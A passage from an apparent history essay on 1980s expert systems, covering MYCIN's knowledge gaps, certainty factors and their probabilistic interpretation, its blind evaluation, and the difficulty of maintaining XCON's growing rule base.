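Harmon called his method "less than scientific" and said his past figures had usually been a little high. Still, sales in both groups rose by around a third in a year when he had expected them to double. A young company that had hired for a doubling could easily fail. Several vendors had already closed in 1987 and 1988, while their customers, by Harmon's account, were growing steadily more confident. He counted several hundred large and medium-sized systems and several thousand smaller ones in use in the United States, and thought 1991 and 1992 would be better still.

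At a 2018 meeting of the industry's founders, transcribed in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Harmon said that the whole market had faded at about the same time, from the cheapest PC tools to the most expensive ones. He thought few companies had ever needed an expert system. Several of the founders flatly disagreed. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the best-known vendors, gave a reason why they might have misjudged demand. Inference was taking in a million dollars a month soon after its product shipped, but the buyers were research groups and early adopters, many of them spending government money. Once they had finished exploring, no second wave of customers followed.

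### Cheaper computers

Some of the most visible failures had little to do with rules. Much expert system software was written in Lisp, the main language of AI research, but Lisp ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the time. Symbolics, Lisp Machines Incorporated and Texas Instruments sold workstations built to run it. Then general-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo became good enough to do the same work for less, because those companies could spread their costs over far more customers. Harmon estimated that Lisp workstations still made up about 20 per cent of the hardware American companies used for expert systems in 1989, but that most buyers had bought them earlier.

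The collapse of this business is almost no evidence of whether expert systems were brittle. It also hardly affected British companies, most of which had built their systems on ordinary personal computers with shells that cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars.

### What researchers feared in 1984

Inflated promises are the explanation that AI researchers themselves anticipated. In 1984, a panel at their main American conference discussed whether the field was heading for a crash. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript. The McDermott cited is Drew McDermott of Yale, who introduced the panel. John McDermott, who built XCON, was also on it.

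Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, five years later, the American military's AI programme and its Japanese rival had both collapsed, every start-up had failed, and researchers were renaming their projects to hide the connection with AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he did not think it likely.

Roger Schank, also of Yale, worried that large companies were all setting up AI groups without enough trained people to staff them, and that many members had simply read a book on the subject. He expected the groups to produce less than their companies hoped, and the companies' presidents to complain to senior people in government, which paid for the research. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected AI to take the blame when people failed because they could not do the hard part, which was analysing the knowledge. He thought the useful mixture was 10 per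 cent AI and 90 per cent everything else.

John McDermott disagreed with the premise. He thought that customers whose expectations proved wrong would become better informed and carry on, as long as a reasonable share of systems were helpful. An audience member then asked for examples of successful systems other than his own, which was "fast becoming ancient history". He named a few, but admitted he did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved.

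Schank came closest to predicting what happened. The panellists worried far more about money, staffing and disappointment than about programs giving wrong answers, which again fits Gill's findings better than it fits the brittleness explanation.

### Selling the engine without the knowledge

The historian Thomas Haigh agrees in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that the winter arrived much as Drew McDermott had described. He attributes the decline of the software market to most companies being unable to develop the skills to use what they had bought. They had paid for systems meant to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain them. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. Feigenbaum told the 2018 meeting that XCON alone cost $2.7 million a year to maintain in 1987 dollars. Few other companies had a task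 valuable enough to justify that expense.

Haigh adds that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up their wages. Some of the developers Gill's companies lost may therefore have left for better pay, regardless of how hard their rules were to maintain.

He compares expert systems with relational databases, which store records in linked tables. Relational databases came out of university and industrial laboratories at about the same time, and start-ups sold them in much the same way, but they became a huge industry. This is probably because a company buying a database already had the records to put in it, whereas a company buying an expert system shell still had to get the knowledge out of its experts. Feigenbaum, who had always ranked knowledge above reasoning, said in 2018, "We were selling reasoning, not answers." Some vendors drew the same conclusion and switched to selling finished applications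 for a single industry.

The reasoning part was also easy to copy. Feigenbaum recalled that some people from Oracle, the database company, decided by the afternoon coffee break of a mid-1980s tutorial that they could build the technology into their own product. Senator confirms that rule processing later became a feature of Oracle and other databases. Programmers had started to drop the label before the market fell. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins met teams in 1987 who were building rules into ordinary software and saw no advantage in telling their customers, because "it is only another software technique".

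Counts of "expert systems" in the 1990s therefore miss some of the rules that companies were still using. But Oracle had taken over only the mechanism for applying rules, and its customers still had to write the rules and keep them correct. So absorption helps explain why the vendors disappeared, but it explains much less about why two-thirds of Gill's finished systems did not last.

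## Why the rules were always incomplete

Getting rules out of experts was so slow that researchers called it the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. MYCIN's builders had already met the problem with the chemistry program DENDRAL. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of their account of the work, describes an early version of DENDRAL that had the atomic weight of carbon written into its code, so a programmer had to change the code whenever a new element or isotope came up. The team gave the program only the knowledge they thought it would need, and new test cases kept exposing gaps. Moving the facts into a separate knowledge base made these gaps easier to fill but didn't help the team find them.

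### From an expert's answers to rules

The MYCIN team and its specialists first had to agree on the basic concepts, such as which properties of an organism mattered. After that, the knowledge engineer and the expert repeated a cycle:

1. The expert tells the engineer which rules to add or change.
2. The engineer edits the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reruns old cases to see whether the answers are still right.
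4. If an old case has gone wrong, the two discuss it and go back to step 1.
5. The expert tries new cases until one goes wrong.
6. If a good number of new cases go right, they stop. Otherwise they go back to step 1.

Knowledge engineers stopped adding rules when the expert could no longer find a case that failed. That is much weaker than showing that the rules cover the field, because it depends on which cases the expert happens to try.

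Discovering which rule was missing was harder than typing one in. Even the 1974 version of MYCIN accepted rules in simple English and printed its translation for the user to approve. The team wrote a separate program, TEIRESIAS, to help find missing rules. *Knowledge Based Systems* reproduces a session in which MYCIN has suggested two possible organisms for a blood infection, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The physician objects that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other organisms should.

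TEIRESIAS displays the rule that led MYCIN to conclude *Pseudomonas*. The rule applies when the organism's broader category is unknown, and the physician confirms that it is correct. But MYCIN should have worked out that this organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then lists two rules that could have established this, one for meningitis in very young infants and one for infections caught in hospital. The physician confirms that both are correct but that neither applies to this patient, and concludes that a rule is missing.

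Every rule involved in this mistake was correct, so proofreading the rules would not have caught it. The gap was found because a specialist noticed the error in a particular patient's case. XCON's experts had likewise supplied most of their special cases only after seeing a wrong diagram. The specialists who worked on MYCIN never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS, but its builders thought the experiment had shown that a specific case was a good way to focus an expert's attention.

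### What the experts left out

Feigenbaum thought that a patient second party could draw out an expert's tacit knowledge, which the expert did not know he had, by working through many specific problems with him. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found that even the rules the experts had stated were incomplete in a way that more cases would not fix.

Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. If the rules contained the experts' knowledge, a tutoring program should have been able to pass it on. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1982; published as a journal article in 1983), he reports his surprise at how little the program could explain. For example, one rule prohibits giving the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained the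 age limit and the prohibition, but nothing about the drug's effect on bones and teeth or why people would want to avoid it.

This made no difference for most children. But a doctor who knows the reason also knows that tetracycline won't kill the patient and the infection might, and can decide to give the drug anyway. Clancey argued that someone who understands a rule can break it deliberately, which a program with only the rule cannot do.

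The experts' strategy was missing as well. MYCIN had a rule that linked alcoholism to certain kinds of bacterial meningitis. In outline, its conditions were:

- the infection is meningitis;
- the only evidence is circumstantial;
- the meningitis is bacterial;
- the patient is over 17;
- the patient is an alcoholic.

The age condition kept MYCIN from asking whether a small child drank alcohol. The rule's writer had put the general conditions first so that the program would settle whether the patient had meningitis, and of what type, before it considered particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to diagnose, but it existed only as the order of clauses in this rule and about 40 like it. MYCIN had no explicit rule for working from the general to the specific, and it did not even include the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

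When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or gave slow and tentative answers. Clancey concluded that they did not consciously go through the intermediate steps in the reasoning, because these steps rarely change from one patient to the next. An interview about what an expert does will therefore tend to produce the shortcut without the reasons for it, even when the expert is hiding nothing.

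Clancey tried to write down the reasons behind MYCIN's rules by rebuilding its knowledge in a new system, NEOMYCIN, which represented the strategy and the categories of disease explicitly. He later became more cautious about the value of stored reasons. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he describes them as rationales that people construct afterwards, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

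The anthropologist Diana Forsythe put more of the blame on the knowledge engineers. After extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems, she argued in *The construction of work in artificial intelligence* (1993) that they used the word "work" very selectively. They left much of what they did out of descriptions of their own jobs, and studied their experts in the same selective way. The resulting knowledge bases were incomplete, so the systems failed in real situations. Practitioners called this falling off the "knowledge cliff" and saw it as a purely technical problem, but Forsythe thought the builders' own unstated assumptions had helped to cause it.

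Some of the builders came to agree with Forsythe, at least in part. *Nontechnical problems in knowledge engineering* (Forsythe and Buchanan, 1992), co-written by Bruce Buchanan, who had been one of the leaders of the MYCIN project, points out that technically trained staff may find a project's nontechnical difficulties harder to recognise. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for a course at MIT, objects that Forsythe looked too narrowly at the engineers. Any formal notation commits its user to a view of what exists and how to reason about it, so it biases the knowledge no matter who does the interviewing. Clancey's findings support both of them. Better observers might have noticed that physicians go from the general to the specific, but MYCIN's rule language had no place to record it.

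Experts also disagreed. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a Xerox system for designing the paper path inside copiers, whose builders found the knowledge spread among many engineers. Some produced plausible designs but could not analyse whether they would work, and others mostly analysed their colleagues' designs. In medicine, specialists disagreed about the answers themselves. When eight of them judged the same prescriptions for the same meningitis patients in a test of MYCIN, any two disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable roughly four times in ten, according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, another chapter by MYCIN's builders. Experts still disagree. In *Systematic culture of central catheters and infections related to catheters*, a recent study of newborns in intensive care, experts chose antibiotics for 123 patients, and their agreement was 0.396 on a scale where 0 is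 chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A knowledge engineer therefore has to either accept the rules of one expert's school or interview several experts and decide between them.

### Cholera and the qualification problem

*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) uses MYCIN to show what happens when a case falls outside the rules. A user tells MYCIN that the patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes such severe diarrhoea that the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up.

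Each step in MYCIN's reasoning was sound. The organism was present, it needed treatment, and tetracycline works against it. But MYCIN lacked the knowledge that the patient had to survive the treatment period, and could not have represented this even if somebody had thought of it. McCarthy found that the program's ontology, the list of the kinds of things it could have information about, included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals.

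MYCIN gave no warning because an inference engine acts only on rules that match the case. If a relevant rule doesn't exist, the engine detects no error and continues with the rules it has. If nobody wrote a rule about a patient's need for fluids, the program treats that patient the same as one who needs none. To tell them apart, it would need a description of what its rules were supposed to cover and a way to compare each case with that description.

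MYCIN did have a crude version of such a check in its vocabulary. The bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease were not understood until after the program was finished, and a user who typed their name got the reply "unrecognized response". This was unhelpful but safe, because the physician learned that the program could not handle the case. The cholera bacterium was in the vocabulary, so the consultation went ahead. MYCIN was therefore most dangerous on cases close enough to its field to be described in its vocabulary.

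McCarthy's wider concern was that adding rules, such as one about fluids, never comes to an end. He called this the qualification problem, meaning that the conditions under which a rule holds cannot all be listed in advance. In his best-known illustration, from a 1980 paper, a rowboat can get someone across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, and they fit the rowlocks. A reader can always add more requirements, and each one makes the rule harder to use.

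Clancey's article gives the example of coccidioidal meningitis, a fungal disease that people catch in California's San Joaquin Valley. A sensible rule might test whether the patient has been there. In the 1970s, however, unusual winds carried the organisms to the San Francisco Bay Area, and cases appeared among people who had not visited the valley. A physician who understood how the infection spreads could work this out, but a rule about travel would need an exception for wind-borne infection, and nobody would have written one beforehand.

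People deal with this partly by convention. McCarthy's example was a customer who orders a birdcage and refuses to pay in full because his bird is a penguin and didn't need a top. A judge would side with the builder, because anyone ordering a cage for a bird that can't fly is expected to mention it. McCarthy and others worked on logics that reason in this way, assuming that nothing is unusual unless the program has information to the contrary. These defaults make the rules much shorter, since the writer no longer has to rule out every exception. But the program still has to recognise an exception when it meets one, and MYCIN could not have treated imminent death as an exception to a two-week course of tablets.

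McCarthy thought that a sensible user who understood MYCIN's limits could get good advice from it, and that a physician would know to treat the diarrhoea. He asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN to doctors for their own computers. Some thought it would be fine if somebody kept the program up to date with new tests, diagnoses and antibiotics. Others thought it was nowhere near usable because it did not recognise its own limitations, and updates would have done little to satisfy them.

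### Certainty factors

MYCIN expressed doubt through certainty factors, which its specialists attached to rules. A certainty factor rates only the evidence for a conclusion, not the chance that the rule base has left something out, so MYCIN could give the cholera advice a high certainty even though following it could kill the patient.

The numbers also had problems of their own. When two rules support the same conclusion, the program has to combine their certainty factors. If both are positive, the formula is:

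CF = CF₁ + CF₂ − CF₁ × CF₂

David Heckerman works through an example in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. Mr Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr Watson, a practical joker, who says that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. The rule "if Watson calls, then the alarm is ringing" has a certainty factor of 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, also calls, and the rule for her calls has a factor of 0.9. Combining the two gives 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95, so the second call closes nine-tenths of the gap between 0.5 and 1.

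The program multiplies factors to carry belief along a chain of rules. If the two calls together support an alarm with a factor of 0.95, and an alarm supports a burglary with a factor of 0.99, then the calls support a burglary with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. When a rule has several conditions joined by "and", the program uses the lowest of their factors.

Shortliffe and Buchanan designed MYCIN's certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory, which seemed to need unrealistic assumptions to be usable in medicine. J. Barclay Adams soon showed, in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), that a substantial part of the scheme was equivalent to probability theory with an assumption of independence. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), Heckerman worked out which assumptions the scheme required.

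His argument uses the likelihood ratio, written λ, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. For λ of 1 or more, Heckerman sets:

CF = (λ − 1) / λ

A factor of 0.5 then corresponds to λ = 2, so Watson is twice as likely to call if the alarm is ringing as if it isn't. Mrs Gibbons's 0.9 corresponds to λ = 10. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, the ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply. That gives λ = 20, and (20 − 1) / 20 is 0.95, as before. MYCIN's formula is therefore Bayes' theorem in another notation, and it is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other both among cases where the conclusion is true and among cases where it is false.

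Heckerman also showed that the rules must form a tree, in which no two lines of reasoning come from a common source, and noted that real applications rarely meet these conditions. He gives the example of the Chernobyl disaster, when radio, television and newspapers all reported thousands of deaths. Suppose each report alone justifies a factor of 0.5. The formula combines the three into 0.875. If all three came from one telephone interview, the combined factor should still be 0.5, but the program cannot detect the shared source.

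MYCIN's own rules could have led to the same kind of double counting. One of them gives *E. coli* a factor of 0.4 in certain meningitis patients who are taking steroids. Another gives it 0.75 when the patient's white blood cell count is very low. If both applied to a patient, the formula would produce 0.85. But Clancey traced both rules to a single idea, that the patient's defences are weak, so the evidence probably overlaps and 0.85 is probably too high. To notice this, a program would have needed the reasons that the experts had left out of the rules.

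Rules also fail when one event has two possible causes. Holmes remembers that earthquakes can set off his alarm, and the radio reports an earthquake. This makes it more likely that the alarm is ringing, so the rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises the probability of a burglary too. That probability should fall, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary would cause errors on days when nobody has telephoned, since the news would then lower Holmes's belief in a burglary for no reason. To get every case right, Heckerman writes, the builder would need a separate rule for each possible combination of observations. The qualification problem thus recurs in numerical form, with eight combinations for three observations and 1,024 for ten.

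Experts also found the numbers awkward to supply. Physicians prefer to estimate how often a disease produces a symptom, but MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease. Some specialists wanted to see similar rules before writing a new one, mainly to judge whether the new evidence was stronger or weaker than evidence they had already rated. The builders had assumed that specialists could write each rule without looking at the others.

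These faults seem to have done MYCIN less damage than the theory might suggest. Clancey and Gregory Cooper varied the certainty factors over a wide range and found that the program's recommendations hardly changed. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the exact numbers. This is good evidence that choosing 0.6 or 0.7 for a rule made little difference. It is weaker evidence about double counting, because the test didn't change the combining formula and used only the ten patients from MYCIN's evaluation. The eventual fix was to stop treating uncertain rules as separate pieces. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Edward Shortliffe, one of the two inventors of certainty factors, recommend belief networks. These are diagrams that record which facts depend directly on which others and are used to calculate with ordinary probabilities.

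### The Dreyfus argument and MYCIN's blind test

The difficulties so far may mean only that experts follow rules and engineers failed to collect them all. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, denied this explanation. He had criticised artificial intelligence since the 1960s, and in *Mind over Machine* (1986) he and his brother Stuart, an engineer, applied this criticism to expert systems.

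Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described five stages of learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, the driver relies less on rules and more on similarity to situations he has met before. An expert sees what to do without working it out. On this account, a knowledge engineer who asks an expert for rules forces him back to the beginner's stage, where he recites rules he remembers but no longer uses, so a program built from them might be competent but would not be expert, however many rules it had.

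They supported this with an experiment on Julio Kaplan, an international chess master. Kaplan added numbers read to him at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He still more than held his own. This suggests that a strong player does not need conscious analysis to find good moves quickly. But Kaplan might have been following rules unconsciously, and one player is a very small sample.

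The best reply to the Dreyfus brothers came from the test in which specialists disagreed so often. Two earlier evaluations of MYCIN had each found about 75 per cent approval of its advice, which disappointed the team, but the judges knew they were assessing a computer. One said of a patient, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge." In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues therefore hid the source of the advice.

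A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis and had a detailed summary written for each. MYCIN, five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed drugs based on the summaries. The researchers added each patient's actual treatment and sent all ten prescriptions per case, in random order, to eight specialists at other institutions, who rated them without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

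| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 42.5% | 0 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but only two ratings out of 80 ahead of the best faculty member. It also did well where people tend to make mistakes. In one case of tuberculous meningitis, five of the nine human prescriptions would not have worked against the disease. Yu and colleagues mention a week of headaches before admission as a subtle clue to tuberculosis. A program that checks every rule will consider a rare illness that a doctor might forget.

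The result counts strongly against the claim that written rules cannot produce expert-level answers, but the test did not examine whether experts think in rules. The Dreyfus brothers were making a claim about how people reach decisions, and a program can reach equally good ones in a different way. *Knowledge Based Systems* reports an experiment that separates the two questions. Michalski and Chilausky built two systems for diagnosing plant diseases, one from rules that an expert had stated and one from rules that an algorithm had extracted from examples. The second performed better, and the expert agreed that its rules were better than his own. So the expert had described his knowledge poorly, as the Dreyfus brothers would expect, but rules could still produce good diagnoses.

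MYCIN's expertise also had limits. *The Problem of Evaluation* describes a later analysis of the same data in which Reed Letsinger scored the eight judges as prescribers too, using cases where a judge's own recommendation matched a prescription the others had rated. The judges averaged about 70 per cent, and half of them scored above the highest-rated of the original ten prescribers. They were specialists who had published on meningitis, so MYCIN was about as good as a strong university department but not as good as the leaders of the field.

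Before the test, somebody had already examined each patient, decided what was relevant and written it down. This was part of the work that the Dreyfus brothers thought distinguished an expert. The human prescribers had to use the same written summaries as MYCIN, which made the comparison fair but removed any advantage that a physician gets from seeing the patient. All ten patients also had infectious meningitis, a disease for which MYCIN had detailed rules. The test could therefore show how good the rules were inside their field, but not how MYCIN would handle a patient like McCarthy's, who had cholera.

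## Why large rule bases were costly to change

When MYCIN's specialists found that a rule was missing, they wrote it. In 1980 this ease of extension looked like a major advantage of rule-based systems. McDermott drew the general lesson from building XCON that with production rules "the job of refining and extending the system's knowledge is quite easy". But Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON still performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change.

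Both statements are consistent with the record. McDermott had tripled the rule base in five months, and later extensions barely changed the existing rules. But he was mostly adding to a program of a few hundred rules that he had written himself. In 1987, Digital's staff were also changing and deleting rules in a program of 6,200.

Bottaci's doctoral thesis, *The Modifiability of Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1985), made this distinction precise by defining an "extension" as a change that adds knowledge without disturbing what is already there. He compared badly structured programs to a house of cards, which is hard to build because a new card often topples the old ones. He thought Davis and King had confused two meanings of "modular". A rule base is modular in that it consists of separate pieces, but those pieces may not suit the changes that people later want to make.

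Bottaci tested the claim on small programs that found routes between towns. NAVIGATE-1 and NAVIGATE-2 both used rules, but NAVIGATE-2 organised the knowledge differently and was easier to modify. NAVIGATE-3 kept that organisation without using rules, and was just as easy to extend. He concluded that ease of modification depends on how the knowledge is organised, and that rules are no better or worse than other notations in this respect. He added that a good organisation helps less if it is hard to see in the notation, because maintainers have to understand the organisation before they can change anything.

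### How the engine chose between rules

XCON's engine often found several matching rules at once. Sometimes the choice made no difference, as when an order included two identical disk drives and XCON could place either one first. When the choice did matter, XCON preferred the special case, the rule that matched all of the other's facts and at least one more. *Pattern-directed Inference Systems*, a set of University of Hamburg lecture slides, lists other methods engines can use, including a preference for rules that use the newest facts and a ban on firing the same rule twice on the same facts.

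XCON also used its preference for special cases to decide when a subtask was finished. Each subtask had a rule whose only condition, in effect, was that the subtask was the current one. Every other rule in the subtask counted as a special case of this rule, so it fired only when no other rule could, and it closed the subtask. Part of the program's order of work therefore depended on which rules happened to have more conditions than others.

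McDermott's 1980 report includes two rules from the subtask of assigning power supplies to circuit boards. In shortened form, they are:

- Rule A: IF the program is assigning a power supply, and a board is in a cabinet, and its position is known, and there is space for a supply at that position, and a supply is available, THEN put the supply in the space.
- Rule B: IF all of this is true, and the board is a unibus adaptor, and a voltage regulator of the right type is available, THEN put in both the supply and the regulator.

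If each clause of A counts as one fact, A matches five facts. B matches the same five, requires a particular type of board, and also matches a sixth fact, the regulator. When an order includes a unibus adaptor and a regulator, both rules match, B takes precedence, and the adaptor gets the regulator it needs.

### An edit that breaks a rule nobody touched

Suppose some supplies reach assembly staff without brackets to hold them or cords to connect them (the bug is invented, but the rules are real). A maintainer finds that rule A placed these supplies and adds two conditions to it, requiring that a bracket and a cord be available. The change is sensible, and it works on the orders that prompted it.

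Then an order arrives with a unibus adaptor, a regulator, a bracket and a cord. Rule A now matches seven facts and rule B matches six. Five of these are shared, but A also uses the bracket and the cord, and B also uses the regulator. Neither set of facts contains the other, so the special-case preference no longer settles which rule fires, and the engine falls back on another criterion. If it prefers recent facts, the outcome depends on whether the regulator or the bracket entered working memory last. *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (Yen, Juang and MacGregor, 1991) describes OPS5, the language of XCON's 1980 rewrite, as judging how specific a rule is by counting its conditions. On that measure A wins by seven to six. If A fires, it fills the space, and the adaptor never gets its regulator.

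Rule B is unchanged and still correct, and it still fires when the bracket or the cord is missing, because A doesn't match those orders. The fault therefore appears on only some adaptor orders, and a maintainer who notices a missing regulator will probably look first at B. The right repair is to add the same two conditions to B, so that it again tests everything A tests and more. But the maintainer has to know that B is an exception to A, and neither rule contains that information. Ripple-down rules, a later method, avoid the problem by attaching each exception to the rule it corrects.

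Other programmers had similar trouble. *A Modifiable Approach to Expert Systems Development*, a report from the University of Maryland, describes three common problems in writing large rule-based programs. Rules matched when they should not have, they ran in an unpredictable or wrong order, and the programs were hard to change. The report attributes all three to the way rule languages choose which rule fires next, and to programmers having little control over that choice or awareness of it.

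### How many pairs of rules there are

The power-supply subtask had only nine rules, so a careful maintainer would probably have spotted the link between A and B. Checking the whole program this way would take much more work, because a program with n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of rules, and in the worst case any pair might interact.

| Version of XCON | Rules | Pairs of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 1979 | about 250 | about 31,000 |
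| McDermott's report, 1980 | 772 | about 298,000 |
| 1987 | 6,200 | about 19 million |

Between the prototype and the 1987 version, the number of rules grew about 25-fold and the number of pairs of rules about 600-fold. About half of the 6,200 rules changed each year, or 12 per working day. Each changed rule could be paired with 6,199 others, so the maintainers would have had about 74,000 pairs to consider every day.

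In practice, the great majority of these pairs could not compete to fire, because XCON's rules were grouped into subtasks and the engine fired only the rules of the current one. In 1980 there were 84 subtasks with about eight rules each, not counting rules that only produced output. Eight rules form 28 pairs, so the 84 subtasks had about 2,350 pairs in total. Without the grouping, the same rules would have formed about 221,000 pairs, nearly a hundred times as many.

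How well this protection lasts depends on how the program grows. If all 6,200 rules had come in subtasks of eight, about 22,000 pairs of rules could have competed. If Digital had instead put them all into the original 84 subtasks, with about 74 in each, the number would have been about 227,000. XCON grew in both ways early on. McDermott added rules to existing subtasks to handle complicated orders, and wrote new sets of rules for component types that the prototype could not configure.

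Grouping also does not remove the dependencies created when one subtask uses facts left by another. To place boards on the unibus, XCON needed the unibus's current length. That length depended on which boxes it had assigned to which cabinets in an earlier subtask, and on the cables between them. A change to the rules for assigning boxes could therefore alter where the boards went, even though the two sets of rules never competed to fire.

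### Tracing the links in the Hubble telescope's rules

One way to find such links is to look for the facts that rules share. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal tried this in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (1987) on a program called Transformation, which turned astronomers' requests for observations into the detailed settings needed to schedule them. The program, written in OPS5, went into operation in December 1985. Eight months later its designer handed the rules to a colleague who had little experience of the project, a change that often ended expert systems in Gill's survey.

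The designer had grouped the rules into files by purpose. This gave the new maintainer examples to copy when writing a similar rule and made faults easier to locate, but it did not help the maintainer work out what else a new rule might affect. Under a simple test from Lindenmayer and colleagues, one rule can affect another if it creates, changes or deletes a fact that the other rule's conditions could match.

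For example, one of the Hubble rules creates a fact recording that the telescope might combine two exposures because they run in parallel. Another rule deletes this fact if the first exposure is an "acquisition", a preliminary step in which the telescope locates its target. If the deleting rule fires first, any other rules that depend on the fact can't fire. Anyone who writes a new deleting rule therefore has to check every other rule that uses the fact.

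A rule base can be drawn as a network in which each rule is a point and each possible effect of one rule on another is an arrow. Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed measuring how tangled a rule base is by dividing the number of arrows by n², the largest number possible for n rules. A result of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other. A large program with a low result can still have many possible interactions, since 0.1 per cent of the maximum for 6,200 rules is about 38,000 arrows.

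The tool to draw this network had not yet been built when the paper was written, and the paper gives no figure for Transformation itself. The test also overestimates the danger, because two rules may share a kind of fact yet never affect each other on any real observation. Still, it is much easier for a maintainer to check a list of 20 rules than to read the whole rule base.

### Digital's remedy, and two others

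Digital responded by rewriting XCON in a new rule language, RIME. Yen and colleagues report that Soloway's group diagnosed the problem as rules whose purpose was unclear, which made them hard for maintainers to understand and modify. Maintainers also had trouble working out where to add something without disturbing the rest. Rules A and B illustrate both problems, since a maintainer can discover that B exists to override A only by comparing their conditions.

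RIME stood for "R1's Implicit Made Explicit", R1 being McDermott's name for XCON. The developer declared each rule's subtask and its role there, such as proposing a possible next step, ruling one out, or carrying out the one chosen. These roles then determined the order of work, instead of a comparison of conditions. *RIME* (Bachant, 1988) presented the language as preliminary work towards a knowledge-acquisition tool, a program that helps collect knowledge from experts.

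RIME probably reduced the maintenance burden, because its design addresses the causes of trouble described above, but the evidence is thin. Soloway and colleagues assessed the new version while Digital was still writing it, so they could judge only its "potential" for easier maintenance. Bachant, one of the assessors, had also worked on the program. A stronger test would have given the same set of changes to maintainers of the old and new versions and counted the hours they took and the faults they introduced. No such comparison seems to have been published, so the size of any reduction is unknown.

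The rewrite was also a large job. In 1980 McDermott's group took four person-months to rewrite 750 rules. At that rate, 6,200 rules would have taken about 33 person-months, and Digital had to switch versions while the old one was changing by a dozen rules a day.

Wright (1993) considered the need to keep XCON's rules current, consistent and valid to be the most serious drawback of the rule-based approach. The paper described AT&T's configurer PROSE, which used description logic, a language for defining classes of things, instead of production rules. The constant changes to XCON's rules are not evidence against RIME, because they mainly reflected Digital's flow of new products. RIME could make each change easier but could not reduce the number needed.

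GTE Laboratories, the research arm of an American telephone company, worked on the same problem with COMPASS, a large expert system that helped staff maintain an electronic telephone exchange. Its builders used one of the newer tools that let programmers combine rules with other styles of programming. Prerau, Gunderson and colleagues (1990), in *Maintainability techniques in developing large expert systems*, report that they successfully used several techniques they had developed to keep the program understandable. COMPASS is evidence that the builders of a big system could plan for maintenance from the start, rather than rewriting the program once it became unmanageable, as Digital did. It is weaker evidence that the planning saved money, because the builders were judging their own methods and the savings would appear only over years of changes by other people.

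Yen and colleagues proposed a more technical solution, a system called CLASP. It uses the meaning of the rules' conditions to work out whether one rule is more specific than another, and shows the programmer the result before the program runs. In their example, a monkey has to fetch bananas hanging from a ceiling, and a programmer adds a case for objects fixed to the ceiling, such as a fan, which the monkey can't remove. Because "fixed on" is defined as a kind of "on", CLASP treats the new case as an exception to the old one. This would help the maintainer of rules A and B, who could see that the edit had removed the relation between them. But the only completed trial in the paper was the monkey problem, with two rules and 14 procedures. A trial on part of XCON's task was still in progress.

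### Looking for contradictions and gaps

A program can find some faults in a rule base without running it on cases. In the early 1980s, researchers from the MYCIN project wrote such a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The basic method is to take all the rules on one question, list the facts their conditions mention, and check which rules apply to each combination of those facts.

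The refund policy from the first section is small enough to check by hand. Its rules depend on three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer bought the item within the last 30 days, whether the box is unopened, and whether the item is faulty. These make eight combinations. One rule gives a refund for recent, unopened purchases and another for faulty goods, and together they cover five combinations. The last rule forbids promising a refund in all other cases, which covers the remaining three. Without that rule, a checker would report three gaps.

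Now the shop adds a rule that no refund is due on sale items. There are now 16 combinations, eight of them for sale items, and in five of those eight the new rule contradicts an old one, as it does for a faulty item bought in a sale. The checker can find all five contradictions at once, which a person reading the rules might not do, but it cannot settle them. Somebody at the shop has to decide which rule takes priority, and consumer law may affect the answer.

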